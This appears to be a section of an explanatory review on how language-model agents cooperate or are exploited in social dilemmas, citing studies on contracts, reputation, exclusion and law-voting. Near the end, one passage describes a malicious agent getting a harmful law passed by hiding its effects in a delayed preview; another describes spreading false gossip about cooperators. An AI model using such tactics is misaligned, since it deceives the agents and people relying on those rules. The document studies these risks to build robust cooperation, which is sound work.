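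A contest for language-model agents had a similar result. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report that 25 teams wrote code around the same model, Gemma 2, for situations such as haggling over prices and organising a strike. The organisers then tested the agents in new scenarios with new partners, some of them uncooperative. The agents scored an average of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and did markedly worse when a scenario required them to discourage antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development, so some agents may have learned to handle particular partners. The model was small, with 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one might adapt better.

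In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.8, above the 0.35 needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation with the payoffs used. People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat and in 84% when they could chat once before each game.

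GPT-5.2 played roughly like tit-for-tat and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. When the players could chat every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the difference was borderline significant.

However, GPT-5.2 is an ordinary chatbot. The studies of COALA-PG, mixed-pool training and Advantage Alignment for language models include no tests against people, or against an agent that tries to harm its partner even when this lowers its own reward. We therefore don't know how their agents would fare with either.

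### What the defences cost

The safest policy in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round, which guarantees a total of at least 0. Tit-for-tat can finish at most 1 point below that, however long the game lasts, because a partner has to cooperate again before it can exploit tit-for-tat a second time. If 10% of partners always defect and the rest play tit-for-tat, then over ten rounds tit-for-tat earns 8.9 points on average and constant defection earns 1.8. An agent that insists on the guarantee therefore gives up 7.1 points on average to avoid a possible loss of 1. In a group, it gives up less, because there is often less cooperation to lose.

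Training against exploiters preserves more cooperation. Advantage Alignment agents reached about 86% of the best possible joint payoff with each other in Split No-Comm. But training can't cover every exploiter, and when Lee and colleagues added extra exploiters to their own method's training, its score in the prisoner's dilemma barely changed. Harmless partners also lose out. When Advantage Alignment agents played unconditional cooperators, the agents earned 134 a round and the cooperators earned 102.7.

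Choosing partners helped the independent learners studied by Son and colleagues. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) extends the idea to language models that rate one another, pass on gossip and change whom they deal with, and reports that this prevents cooperation from collapsing. Newcomers without a record are worse off if others avoid them. A malicious agent can also easily do harm by spreading false gossip about a cooperator. In the mixed pool studied by Weis and colleagues, knowing the partner's identity ended cooperation entirely.

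Exclusion permanently stops a constant defector, but it also removes honest agents that defect by mistake. If honest agents make this mistake in 1% of rounds and a single defection leads to exclusion, an honest agent has a 9.6% chance of being excluded within ten rounds and a 63% chance within a hundred. Waiting for a second defection reduces the ten-round figure to 0.4%, but it gives every deliberate defector another chance to exploit somebody.

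Language models also seem reluctant to exclude one another. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents in GovSim's fishery wrote laws as short programs, previewed their effects in a simulation and voted on them. Of the proposed laws, 16.9% had previews showing that a named member would be removed, and only 1.6% of those passed. Rehm's games included no saboteur, and removal was often a way to save a lake that couldn't feed everyone. Agents might be more willing to expel a member that had done something wrong.

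Exclusion also works only when there is a culprit to exclude. In the energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the households drained their reserve even though none of them was a saboteur.

### Are written rules safer?

In theory, contracts hold up well against all four kinds of agent. The contract described earlier makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, so a selfish exploiter has no reason to defect. Under this contract, a cooperator averages 0.75 a round against a random agent and gets 0.5 a round against a constant defector, where tit-for-tat would get 0 after the first round.

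The contract also deters agents with some malice. Against a cooperator, the agent that subtracts s times its partner's payoff from its own would value cooperating at 1 − s and defecting at 0.5 − 0.5s, so it cooperates whenever s is below 1. A payment of 2 would deter it from defecting however large s was. But an agent with s above 1 would refuse to sign, because it values mutual defection at 0 and mutual cooperation at less than 0. Contracts therefore work against such agents only if somebody can impose them and the agent has something to pay with.

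In theory, a mediator of the kind described earlier works even better than tit-for-tat. It guarantees a player a payoff of at least 0, and the player loses no cooperation with others that delegate, whereas tit-for-tat can't provide both.

Contracts did better than repeated play in CoopEval, at least before selection, but none of the benchmark's six models was an adversary. Tewolde describes tests against deceptive and exploitative agents as ongoing work.

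Rehm's results are less encouraging. When fish were plentiful, the power to make laws raised the share of communities that survived without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake couldn't support everyone, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. Communities that can enforce their rules can still fail because they don't pass the right one in time.

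Written rules also give an adversary something new to attack. In a controlled test, Rehm had language models vote on the same removal law with different previews. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later round, so the preview showed no effect. Letting the voters read the whole program didn't eliminate the difference, although most of them described the removal in their own words. A malicious member could therefore get a harmful law passed by delaying its effects.

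A rule given only as an instruction to one agent is even weaker. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, the untrained model prompted to reciprocate played something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not cooperate robustly in either negotiation game, where it is less obvious what counts as a defection. The trained agents did better in both negotiation games.

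Written rules therefore seem to work better than learned reciprocity when defection is easy to recognise and someone outside the game can collect the fine, especially against agents that their partners' reactions cannot influence. Learned reciprocity seems to work better when the terms are hard to specify or the adversary helps write them. This comparison combines results from different games and models. A direct test would put the same four kinds of agent into one game, once with contracts and once with trained reciprocators, and measure how much the saboteurs take and how much cooperation the other agents lose.
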